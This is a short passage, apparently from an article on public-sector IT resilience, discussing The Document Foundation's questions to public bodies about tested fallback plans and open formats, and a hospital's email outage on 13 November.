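The Document Foundation's *Questions for Public Administrations* (2026) asks public bodies when they last tested their fallback plans and whether their contracts require open data formats and a tested exit strategy. The foundation promotes open-source office software, so it has an interest in the answers, but the questions are useful whichever software a public body prefers. Open formats let a public body move its documents over a period of months, but they would not have restored a hospital's email on the morning of 13 November,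 when staff needed a list of phone numbers and a way to communicate that did not depend on Microsoft.
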